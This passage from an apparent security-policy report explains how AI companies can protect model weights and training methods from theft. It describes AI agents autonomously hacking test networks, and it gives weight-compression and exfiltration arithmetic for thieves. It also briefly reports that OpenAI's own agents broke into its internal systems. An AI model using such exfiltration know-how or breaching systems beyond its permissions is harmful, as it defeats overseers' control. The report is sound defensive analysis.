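Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. Both observations can be true, because an attacker who switches from working by hand to using an agent increases the number of AI-assisted attacks but not the total number of attacks.

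This is stronger evidence that criminals have caught up with known state methods than that states have no secret ones. The NCSC only learns of attacks that somebody notices, so its count is most likely to miss the quietest intrusions. Still, non-state attackers already use AI agents, so it is wrong to plan as if only states will.

### How well AI can break into a network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures AI models' hacking ability by having them attack simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, is a weakly defended network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

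The institute then spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder test, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the test has stronger security controls and no deliberate way in for the models to find. On 1 December 2026, the institute announced that two OpenAI models had beaten it without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

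| Model | Runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, something the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

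Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three limits of the test, and they differ in how much they matter to an AI company:

- **The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.** The result therefore overstates what a customer could do with the public version. It is a fairer picture of what a thief could do with stolen weights, since nobody would be monitoring the thief and the thief could train away the model's refusals.
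- **No security team was watching.** This is the most important limit. Noisy behaviour costs an agent nothing in an empty simulation, but in a well-run company it might lead to discovery within hours.
- **A setup error gave the models a head start in the form of extra access.** A real attacker might begin with a similar advantage, for example by buying a stolen password or recruiting an employee.

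Irregular, a security company, tests whether AI models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". These results do not cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI considers both Astra models to have "Critical" hacking ability, and the institute said its results supported this view. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

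The prices matter as much as the success rate. At $168 a run, $100,000 pays for nearly 600 runs. A criminal gang can afford that, so the greater funding that sets states apart in the first premise is less of an advantage. It still helps in other ways, such as paying for a copy of the target's equipment to practise on.

Progress has also been faster than the institute expected. It measures hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need, and tracks the longest tasks that the best models can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have beaten that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over one year, the length would grow almost 3-fold at the slower rate and almost 6-fold at the faster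 one, and over two years the multiples would be 8 and 34. That range is too wide for plans for 2028 to rely on a precise forecast.

### Who gets the strongest models first

American companies make the strongest models, and each has its own model before any customer does. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, before OpenAI released it. While an earlier Astra model was still unreleased, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had Critical capability, and that it had scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls in response.

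Anthropic's Project Glasswing (2026) let selected defenders use Mythos Preview first, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Such early access weakens the assumption that states get new models as soon as their targets do.

Outsiders gained access to Mythos despite the restrictions. A company outside the programme benefits when its software vendors fix their products, but it cannot use the model to check its own network. Many of an AI company's suppliers are probably in this position, and the Mercor breach showed how much a supplier can expose.

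Defenders have only months to use their lead. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI reported that a separate British and American test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, also found that it trailed the leading American closed models.

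A lag of a few months matters when ability grows this fast. If the length of task a model can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks between about a third and a little over half as long as the leading model can. The lag also gives a rough date for when everyone will have today's abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so if the lag holds, an open-weight equivalent would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. The institute cautions that its comparison does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the big jumps closed models made in 2026.

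A Chinese intelligence service could get access earlier. If a Chinese developer finishes a model two months before publishing it and lets the service use it immediately, the service's lag shrinks by two months. No public evidence shows that this happens, but outsiders would have difficulty detecting it. States can also rent better models than they can download, as GTG-1002 did, but they risk being caught.

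AI companies could therefore be an exception to the third premise, because they have the best models before any attacker and staff who know how to use them. But they do not always use this advantage. In 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into its internal systems even though the company had some of the world's best hacking models. A company benefits from its head start only if it uses the new model to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems before releasing it.

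### Whether one theft makes the next easier

A stolen model helps with the next theft only if it is better at hacking than any model the thief can already rent or download. An unreleased frontier model would meet this condition for a while. If free equivalents appear four to seven months after release, a state that steals a model three months before release has seven to ten months with a model that no other attacker can run privately.

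That is long enough for a serious campaign against the same company or its rivals. A cycle in which each theft makes the next one easier is less likely. The original owner has the same model and can use it to look for weaknesses in its own security. The owner may also have a stronger model by the time the state is using the stolen one. Each cycle would need another successful theft before the benefit of the last one expired. There is also no public example of such a cycle.

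The claim is strongest for a developer that does not realise its model has been stolen. It will keep assuming its attackers have weaker AI than it does, when they may have its best model. A developer that discovers the theft can at least quickly search its systems for any vulnerabilities the stolen model could find.

### What a planner should assume over the next one to two years

Planners should assume that by the end of 2027 a capable state will be able to hack with a model at least as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, with no safeguards and no outside monitoring. Open-weight models now trail the best closed models by four to seven months. Even if that gap doubled, a model equivalent to Astra would be free to download between July 2027 and January 2028.

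Planners should assume that criminals will have the same AI model as state hackers. Defences against AI-driven hacking are then worth paying for even if no foreign state ever attacks, so they are easier to justify than measures needed only against spy agencies.

Much of this defence is established best practice, which the NCSC says would prevent nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it has seen, according to Martin. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that, in the NCSC's forecast for 2028, attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in outdated technology on a large scale. An AI company should expect attackers to find any forgotten key or unpatched server within hours of looking. It can count on AI agents being noisy in early 2027, but would be unwise to do so in 2028.

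Against a state, that work is necessary but not enough. As AI makes technical skill easier to obtain, states keep the advantages that a model cannot supply, such as the ability to recruit an employee, intercept a hardware delivery or wait years for an opening. A planner should picture an intelligence service that does all of this and also has AI agents running around the clock to exploit whatever access its people gain. The planner need not assume that the service has a better model than its target, unless there are signs that it has stolen one.

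An open-weight model completing Zero Energy before March 2027 would justify planning for something worse, because it would mean the gap had closed faster than AISI's figures suggest. An AI agent repeatedly getting through a hardened network while a competent security team is watching for it would also justify such planning.

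## Choosing which secrets to protect and how strongly

An AI company has to decide, for each secret, which attackers to defend against. Protecting every document against an intelligence service would greatly slow research, and most of what a company writes down is of no use to a foreign state.

### Rating each secret

1. List the secrets, including where every copy is and who knows them.
2. Rate the harm if someone stole each one, counting the company's losses and the public's separately.
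3. Work out who could use it, including anyone who might buy it from the thief.
4. Estimate how soon rivals would have it anyway.
5. Choose the strongest attacker that it is worth paying to stop.

A list of secrets to protect should start from what a rival would want to know, because a list of servers and folders will miss a method that exists mainly in chat messages and a few researchers' heads.

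Asking who could use a secret often shortens the list of attackers. For example, thieves who lack the chips to run a model can't use its stolen weights, and a launch date matters to a competitor but rarely to an army.

An estimate of how soon rivals will catch up tells a company how long each secret needs protection. The company can base it on how long its earlier methods took to appear in competitors' papers or open-weight models. The estimate also rules out measures that would come too late, such as a secure building that takes three years to finish when rivals will find the method in six months.

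### RAND's five security levels

For the last step, most of the field uses a scale that RAND published in 2024. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker a system should withstand and includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates, access limited to what each job needs |
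| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops, encrypted transfers, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people for sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state hacking groups | Isolated storage for weights, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
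| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states make their top priority | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, suppliers limited to the company itself or extremely reliable sources |

RAND's security levels don't cover insider threats until SL3, though RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. SL2 is therefore too low for any secret that a departing employee would want to take.

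At SL4, the company stops trusting software and ordinary hardware at the most critical points. For example, it can use hardware to limit the rate of outgoing data. At one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to leave the building, even if an attacker controlled every computer inside. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

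RAND also calls for more independent layers of security as the levels rise, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. But strong security in one area does not make up for a gap in another. An attacker can steal a forgotten copy of the weights from a poorly defended server without having to breach the main one.

The scale is a rough guide, especially at the top. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about details of SL3. Their views diverged further on the higher levels, where some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's wording reflects this uncertainty, saying that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers that level is meant for, but that someone could "plausibly" claim an SL5 system stops most of them.

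The scale is also out of date, because it relies on experts' judgments of what each kind of attacker could do in 2024, before AI agents could break into a hardened test network for $168. Criminals may now be able to carry out attacks that the experts expected only from states, so a company that met the SL3 checklist in 2024 should test whether its defenses still keep out the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop.

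RAND wrote its checklists for model weights only. To protect a method or a plan, a company can use RAND's scale to choose which attacker to defend against, but it has to work out the security measures itself.

### Why SL5 may take years

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make it possible. It has worked with security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists, and published a first draft of a standard in March 2026.

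Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. They can spend several years and up to $1 billion on one operation. The draft concentrates on the defences that a company would have to start years in advance:

- **Buildings.** Anyone with network access to the secrets works in a windowless, shielded room with interlocking doors. Shielding matters because equipment leaks information. Arnold cites a report by the company Gladstone AI about an attack that reconstructs a small model's architecture from its hardware's power consumption alone.
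- **Chips.** The AI chips must protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them or can physically tamper with them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for some of this protection, and commercial chip makers do not design against physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to ask for them while the chips are still on the drawing board.
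- **People.** A private company cannot vet staff as thoroughly as a government can, and the task force is unsure whether private vetting could ever be enough.
- **Incoming data.** An attacker can hide malicious content in training data. Nobody knows how to detect this reliably when the attacker is sophisticated.

SL5 would also require companies to keep the weights in a sealed-off part of the network inside a single building and to use encrypted drives for any large transfer to another site. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several data centres.

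Some of the missing parts have been on wish lists for a while. In 2024 RAND recommended developing a specialised hardware device to hold weights. Two years later, the experts behind *AI Security Priorities* still ranked a tamper-resistant module for weights among the ten most important things to develop. (Some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI companies.)

The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. That may be too late for a company close to automating AI research, which is the main case the task force has in mind. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) calls it plausible that its systems could do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. A company that reaches that point before SL5 is available will have to either accept weaker protection or hold the model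 back.

Anthropic has partly tried this way of working. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic planned in February to build a small mock-up of its research under extreme security, including isolated networks. In May it postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September to concentrate on more ordinary improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and measured how much they slowed work, but had not focused on physical security to match. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". This is encouraging, but running a finished model in isolation is easier than doing all the research that way.

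### Where the leading companies say they stand

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe what a company will do as its models become more dangerous. They are mostly voluntary, and they cover the security a company aims for much more than the security it has.

Anthropic uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), whose numbers do not match RAND's. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that Claude Opus 4 would be its first model released with ASL-3 protections. The same month, the company narrowed what ASL-3 security covers. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the exclusion grew from only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.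 RAND's SL3, by contrast, is supposed to stop insiders.

Anthropic had also promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level, but it dropped this approach in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now argues some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for any developer whose AI can automate research, but the company says it cannot commit to this alone.

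This argument has some merit, because a thief who wants a powerful model needs to steal only one. Suppose three companies have equally good models and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 27 per cent. If one company cuts its own risk to 2 per cent, that chance falls only to 21 per cent, but if all three do so it falls to 6 per cent. The argument fails for a company that is clearly ahead, since nobody else has an equivalent model to steal. Anthropic accepts this, and promises to delay development if necessary when it has, or is about to have, such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will.

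It currently plans to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, some months after the date when it thinks its models might be able to automate research.

**Google DeepMind**'s *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its security recommendations on what a model can do. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, mass manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Level 2+ is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The framework recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that can replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

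Google DeepMind's reasons are close to the rating steps above. It accepts that states might want a model that is good at hacking, but thinks defenders could adapt if one were stolen, so stronger security would not be worth the harm to innovation. That judgement looks optimistic after this year's results on AI hacking, and defenders can adapt only if they know that someone has stolen the model.

Google DeepMind's framework gives the company a lot of discretion. The company follows RAND's goals but not its lists of measures. It can also accept a lower security level if its protections at least match those others apply to similar models, but if every company used that rule, none would have to improve.

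METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists OpenAI's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, among twelve. OpenAI's "Critical" hacking rating for its Astra models describes what a thief would gain by stealing them, not how hard they are to steal.

Outsiders have little more than informed guesses about which security level (SL) companies have reached. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suggested that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. It added that no company says this publicly.

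Outsiders can check very little of how AI companies protect their secrets. Companies have good reason to keep details of their defences from attackers, and Anthropic redacts its public roadmap partly for that reason. Its policy provides for outside reviewers to see nearly complete versions of its risk reports, but a review is mandatory only if a report on a model that can automate AI research is heavily redacted, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests one. The reviewers must be experts in testing models for dangerous abilities, but the policy does not require experience in breaking into networks. A separate yearly review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether they worked. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises that framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

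A government that wants to know whether a company has reached SL3 will therefore have to send in its own testers or pay for independent ones. Until then, public security failures are some of the best evidence available. Anthropic's accidental publication of its own source code shows that a company can protect its weights carefully and still make a basic mistake elsewhere, though it does not show that the weights were exposed.

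### Three secrets, three levels

In this example with invented figures, a company that already has SL2 security throughout has an unreleased model, a new training method that rivals will probably rediscover in six months, and a plan for a product launching in two months. The harm from each theft is averaged over the secret's life, because a theft on the last day does little damage. Stealing the method would cost $480 million on the first day and nothing after six months, so the average is $240 million.

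| | Model weights | Training method | Product plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the company | $4 billion | $120 million | $10 million |
| Harm to the public | $20 billion | $120 million | None |
| Who could use it | States, and criminals with enough chips | AI developers with chips and skilled staff | Competitors |
| Time until it loses its value | 1 year | 6 months | 2 months |
| Attacker to withstand | Intelligence agencies' standard operations | Insiders and industrial spies | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
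| Level | SL4 | SL3 | SL2 |
| Extra spending | $500 million | $3 million | $50,000 |

Moving the weights from SL2 to SL3 costs $100 million and cuts the chance of theft that year from 15 to 8 per cent. This saves the company alone an expected $280 million, so it will pay for SL3 without outside help. SL4 costs another $400 million and cuts the chance to 3 per cent. As in the earlier example of why companies protect too little, this five-point cut is worth $1.2 billion to society but only $200 million to the company. SL4 is therefore the right level, but the company would choose SL3 on its own.

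If SL5 were available for another $2 billion and cut the chance of theft to 1 per cent, it would avoid only $480 million in expected losses. The extra protection would be worth its cost if a theft would do more than $100 billion of damage. Theft of a model that can automate AI research might do that much damage, but theft of most other models would not.

Restricting the method to the people who need it and watching for leaks would cost $3 million. This would cut the chance of theft from 20 to 10 per cent, avoiding $24 million in expected losses. An SL4 research environment would cost $200 million over the six months and, even if it worked perfectly, would avoid only another $24 million.

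That changes if the company assesses all its methods together. If the same environment protected 20 methods of this kind, it could avoid up to $480 million in losses. A company that rates its methods one at a time will never build such an environment, even though it always has new methods to protect. It should rate secrets individually when choosing measures it can put in place quickly, and as groups when choosing measures that take longer.

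The company spends $50,000 on checking who can open the launch plan, which cuts the chance of a leak from 5 to 1 per cent and reduces expected losses by $400,000. Spending more would be a waste, and the company can stop protecting the plan at launch. But if the plan explains how the new training method works, it needs the same protection as the method. Deleting the explanation is usually cheaper.

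The chances of theft are guesses, but SL4 is worthwhile for the weights as long as it lowers the chance by at least 1.7 percentage points, a third of the reduction assumed above.

### Too many secrets, or the wrong ones

A company worried about theft may mark everything secret. Staff with deadlines get around the restrictions by sending locked documents from personal accounts, photographing screens or moving discussions to apps that the security team cannot see. The most important secrets then end up outside the company's protections.

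Overclassification is fairly easy to spot. Most documents carry the highest label, and hardly any lose it. Requests for exceptions pile up, or stop because people have given up. When asked why a particular document is secret, staff cannot say who would want it. Expiry dates help because when a label lapses after, say, six months, somebody has to decide whether it is still needed.

Two designs for strict security put the heaviest restrictions on a small area so that most people can work normally. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding in the sealed-off area that holds the weights, but elsewhere on the isolated network they would allow experiments with code that has not passed full human review. In 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers "robust, user-friendly tooling" that did not require direct access to weights.

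It is a mistake to guard the weights closely while the methods behind them circulate freely in chat and shared documents. The published frameworks make this mistake easy because RAND's checklists, the security levels in Google DeepMind's framework, and the SL4 recommendation in Anthropic's are all about weights. A company could meet all of them while every employee and contractor could read its best training methods. Methods shared this widely are exposed to theft, as the 2023 break-in at OpenAI's staff forum shows.

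Some plans protect more than model weights. Anthropic's 2024 list included restricting access to training techniques by role. The draft SL5 standard covers research that would help a rival build a comparable model, and its requirements for buildings depend partly on whether the company wants to protect methods as well as weights.

A company can test in an afternoon whether an ordinary employee account exposes its secrets. It picks a valuable method from the past month and asks someone on an unrelated team to find it using only their normal account. If that person can piece the method together from chat messages, slides and meeting notes, anyone who steals their password can too.

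## Building the protection inside a company

A security team can sensibly start with the model weights, reducing the number of copies and then the number of people who can access them. Encryption, limits on outgoing data and monitoring are all cheaper with fewer copies and fewer people to cover. Securing methods and people comes afterwards and is harder.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

Copies of a model's weights accumulate because training runs save them at intervals, teams copy models for testing, and backups remain after projects end. In 2024, one of RAND's most urgent recommendations was to move all copies to a few monitored systems. RAND found that companies had not yet fully carried out its urgent recommendations, but thought they could complete most of them within about a year.

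Keeping fewer copies of a model lowers the risk of theft. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least one is 26 per cent with 30 copies and 5 per cent with five. A company can't keep just one copy of a commercial model, because the model has to run in several data centres, often on rented chips. Having fewer copies also inconveniences researchers, who have to wait for a shared machine when they would rather debug a model on their own.

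Most staff can use a model without access to the file that contains its weights. They can send an experiment to the server and get the results back while the weights stay where they are. This stops someone with a stolen password from simply downloading the model. It is most inconvenient for researchers who study a model's internal workings, because their experiments produce a lot of data. Administrators sometimes need deeper access, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend granting for one stated task, with permission that expires automatically.

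A second person should have to approve the most sensitive actions. In May 2025, Anthropic announced this rule for access to model weights. The rule stops a lone insider, or a hacker who controls one account. A company can build it into its encryption by splitting a key among several people, so that nobody holds all of it.

Two-person approval fails if both people are involved in the theft or if the second approves every request. An engineer who gets 60 requests a day will probably stop reading them but could examine six properly, which is another reason to narrow access first. The main drawback is delay, especially when something breaks at three in the morning and only one engineer is awake.

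### Encryption while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing covers part of this gap by running the model in a sealed-off area of the hardware that the machine's administrators cannot read. The hardware proves which software it is running before it receives the decryption key. This helps against a hacker who has taken over the surrounding computer, or a dishonest employee of a cloud provider.

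Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, put the delay at roughly 10 to 20 per cent, so an answer that took ten seconds would take 11 or 12. They say most models therefore run without this protection. It also has two gaps. Every machine that handles the weights must support it, and current AI chips restrict who can read their main memory but do not encrypt its contents. Someone with physical access to the hardware might therefore still get the weights. Jain and colleagues promote their own remedy, software that scrambles where the weights sit in memory, but they present it as an additional measure that makes theft harder and do not claim that it makes theft impossible.

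Confidential computing helps researchers less than it helps customers. *AI Security Priorities* notes that most work so far covers running finished models and leaves out training. Companies are also unsure how to investigate an incident inside an area they have made unreadable.

### Limits on outgoing data

A thief who reaches the weights over a network still has to get them out. The time this takes follows from a simple formula:

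days needed = size ÷ (compression ratio × undetected daily outflow)

If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief who can send out 10 gigabytes a day unnoticed needs 200 days to steal them, or 12.5 days if the thief compresses them 16-fold first.

The outflow in the formula is only the data that can leave *undetected*, not the total. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, or about 30 kilobytes. That comes to three terabytes of legitimate traffic a day, more than the size of the whole model in this example, so a cap on the company's total traffic would be useless. The company has to limit each server or connection separately and check that what leaves looks like answers to customers.

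Sending video to users makes it much harder to limit a server's outgoing bandwidth. Half an hour of video takes over a gigabyte, the same amount of data as 37,500 users' text for a day. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping a language model's weights on separate servers from those that send images, sound and video to users, so that the servers holding the weights need only a low-bandwidth connection.

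In 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outbound data preliminary. It expected them to become tight enough to make it very difficult to steal model weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had compromised much of its network. It also found the work useful in itself, because it had to learn what data was leaving its systems and why. The limits mean that researchers have to arrange in advance to move a large dataset or a model to another site.

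Slowing a thief down helps only if somebody is looking. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection each day, which gives the following chances that a thief finishes without being caught:

| Chance of detection each day | 200-day theft | 12.5-day theft |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 99% |
| 1% | 13% | 88% |
| 5% | Under 0.01% | 53% |

At the study's rate of 0.1 per cent, even the 200-day theft usually succeeds, so the outflow limit achieves little. At 1 per cent, compression turns a theft that would probably fail into one that would probably succeed. The company could bring the time back to 200 days by cutting the undetected outflow to a sixteenth, or 625 megabytes a day.

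### How much a thief can compress a model

Developers who compress a model want the result to run quickly, but a thief can accept a compressed file that doesn't work until someone unpacks and retrains it. Brown and colleagues tested how much difference this makes, using two small open-weight models from the Qwen2 family.

They reduced the smaller model, which has 1.5 billion weights, to 1.15 bits per weight and then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. They describe this as 16-fold compression, but models usually store each weight in 16 bits, so the figure is closer to 14-fold.

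The larger model, with 7 billion weights, did worse. At 1.52 bits per weight, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, where guessing would get about 25. At 3.01 bits, roughly fivefold compression, it still scored 65.5. But it received only a twentieth as much retraining as the smaller model, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues suspect larger models are easier to compress, and estimate that one with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold, but they did not test whether it would still work.

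A compression ratio of 16 is therefore reasonable for planning, but nobody has measured it on a frontier model. If a two-terabyte model can shrink only fivefold, the theft in the example takes 40 days. It takes just over six days at 32-fold, the study's assumed ratio for a model the size of GPT-4. The study also leaves out the computation that compression requires. A thief would have to run it on the company's own machines, so it is worth setting an alarm for unexplained heavy computing jobs.

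Brown and colleagues tried three defences that change the weights themselves:

- **Training the model to resist compression.** This made the weights 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress, which would add little more than a day to the 12.5-day theft.
- **Changing the weights regularly without changing what the model does.** The idea is that pieces stolen on different days won't fit together. The researchers found a way round this for a single layer of a model, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.
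- **Hiding a signature in the weights.** It records where and when the company held that copy. Adding one took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training intact.

They favour the signature because it is cheap and works. But it does not stop a theft, and the company can read it only by getting hold of the stolen weights, which may never be possible if an intelligence service runs the model privately. The study did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the signature.

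### Noticing a theft and stopping it

Logs should record who opened the weights, which programs accessed them and how much data was sent out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest writing the most important logs to storage that nobody can overwrite, so that an intruder cannot erase the evidence. Monitoring software learns how each account is normally used and raises an alarm when that changes.

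Most alarms about suspicious account activity are false. If a company monitors 2,000 accounts and each has a 1 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm on any working day, its investigators face 5,000 false alarms a year and might miss a real one. If only 50 accounts can access the model weights and the strictest alarms cover just those, the investigators face 125 false alarms a year from them.

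Companies also need to have outsiders attack them, as RAND recommends. A good exercise gives the testers an ordinary employee's account and asks them to get a dummy file as large as the model weights out of the building. This tests whether the alarm goes off and whether anyone responds. The drawbacks are that the exercise takes staff time and shows the testers where the weak points are. The results also cover only what the contract allows, so testers who may not approach employees or enter the offices will learn nothing about the risk of bribery or burglary.

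Once a theft begins, the company may have days or only hours to stop it. It should decide in advance who can cut the connection and how long a service interruption it will accept. One person should be able to stop data leaving, but restoring the connection should require two. Once the connection is cut, the team can isolate the affected machines, replace keys and passwords, and check every other copy of the weights. The isolated machines should stay on to preserve evidence in memory.

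Stopping a theft late is still worthwhile. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, so interrupting a 12.5-day theft on the tenth day could save most of the value. Some alarms will be false and leave customers without service for an hour, and a company that can't tolerate this will hesitate when an alarm is real.

### Secrets too small for outflow limits

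Suppose a 100-kilobyte document describes a new training method. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief could send it out in less than a second. To make the theft take 200 days, the company would have to limit outgoing data to 500 bytes a day, or about 80 words. Employees couldn't work under that limit, and one could still explain the method to someone in person.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat dividing knowledge between teams as the main principle for protecting methods. A company might, for example, separate new model designs from techniques for preparing training data, or current methods from future research plans. Someone who breaks into one team's files or recruits one of its members then gets only part of what they need to build a comparable model.

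The separation can start as a habit of sharing sensitive results only with colleagues who need them. At the equivalent of SL3, it becomes formal, with a list of who belongs to each group, code names, and confidentiality agreements that refer to the group. At SL4 each group has its own encryption keys, and at SL5 people with the most sensitive knowledge work in only one group. Research suffers at that point, because many good ideas come from combining work in different areas. Two teams may also spend months solving the same problem.

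Document controls support the division. Each document carries a label listing who may read it, and staff clear desks and whiteboards when they leave. To limit the number of complete copies, a company can have software assemble the full recipe for a training run only when the run starts. It can also give each team a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. The differences have to be harmless so that they don't mislead the company's own researchers.

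None of this works when a researcher passes on a method from memory in their own words, so a company also has to pay attention to the people who know its methods.

### Screening, monitoring and departures

Ordinary background checks cover little more than criminal records and past jobs. According to *AI Security Priorities*, they miss serious debts, contact with foreign intelligence services and vulnerability to coercion. The paper recommends checking staff with sensitive access for these risks, and checking again when their access changes. The government can investigate some of the risks much better than an employer can. A company can at least confirm a new remote employee's identity by meeting them in person before it sends a laptop.

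Screening is better at catching false identities than changes in loyalty. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for money and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency spied out of conviction, and both held US security clearances at the time.

Monitoring continues after employees have been screened. At the equivalent of SL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have a company watch for unusual account activity and randomly check desks and devices. At SL4, it would also compare building records, travel and unusual meetings, and even look at the content of messages. Employees would have to report relationships that could expose them to pressure. Compulsory holidays, also at SL4, are much less intrusive. A colleague takes over the job and may notice something wrong.

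Researchers can leak secrets unintentionally, for example by answering a stranger's technical questions too fully during an enjoyable conversation at a conference. A general warning about spies does little to prevent this, because researchers don't always know which details their employer considers sensitive. A short list of the topics that are currently secret is more useful.

Some employees are coerced into stealing. Extortion often starts when an employee does a small favour for a recruiter, who then says it was a crime and threatens to report it. In the worst cases, a foreign government threatens the employee's family. If telling the employer would end the employee's career, keeping quiet and handing over a file may look safer. A company can make reporting easier by promising in advance that anyone who comes forward will keep their pay and their job, even if they have to leave sensitive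 work for a while. It should also name someone who will handle these reports confidentially and knows which authorities to call.

The company cannot protect an employee's parent or sibling in another country, but it can limit what the employee can give away. An employee who truthfully says "I can't open those files" is less useful to a recruiter. Narrow access therefore protects staff as well as secrets, and managers would do well to explain it to them that way.

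When someone leaves, the company should close their accounts immediately, collect their devices, have them confirm that no files remain in personal accounts, and remind them which subjects they must keep confidential. It should also review several months of their downloads. Linwei Ding took Google's files over 2022 and 2023 while he still worked there, so a check on his last day would have come too late. Departure checks only cover files, so a researcher still leaves with whatever they remember.

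### Foreign-born researchers, hiring and trust

The strictest rules affect foreign-born researchers the most. At the equivalent of SL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit certain methods to people cleared by a single country and would rule out routine sharing with foreign nationals on staff. Their lower levels contain no such ban, but SL4 requires approval for international travel and disclosure of sensitive relationships, which burdens someone whose parents live in China or Iran much more than someone whose parents live in Ohio.

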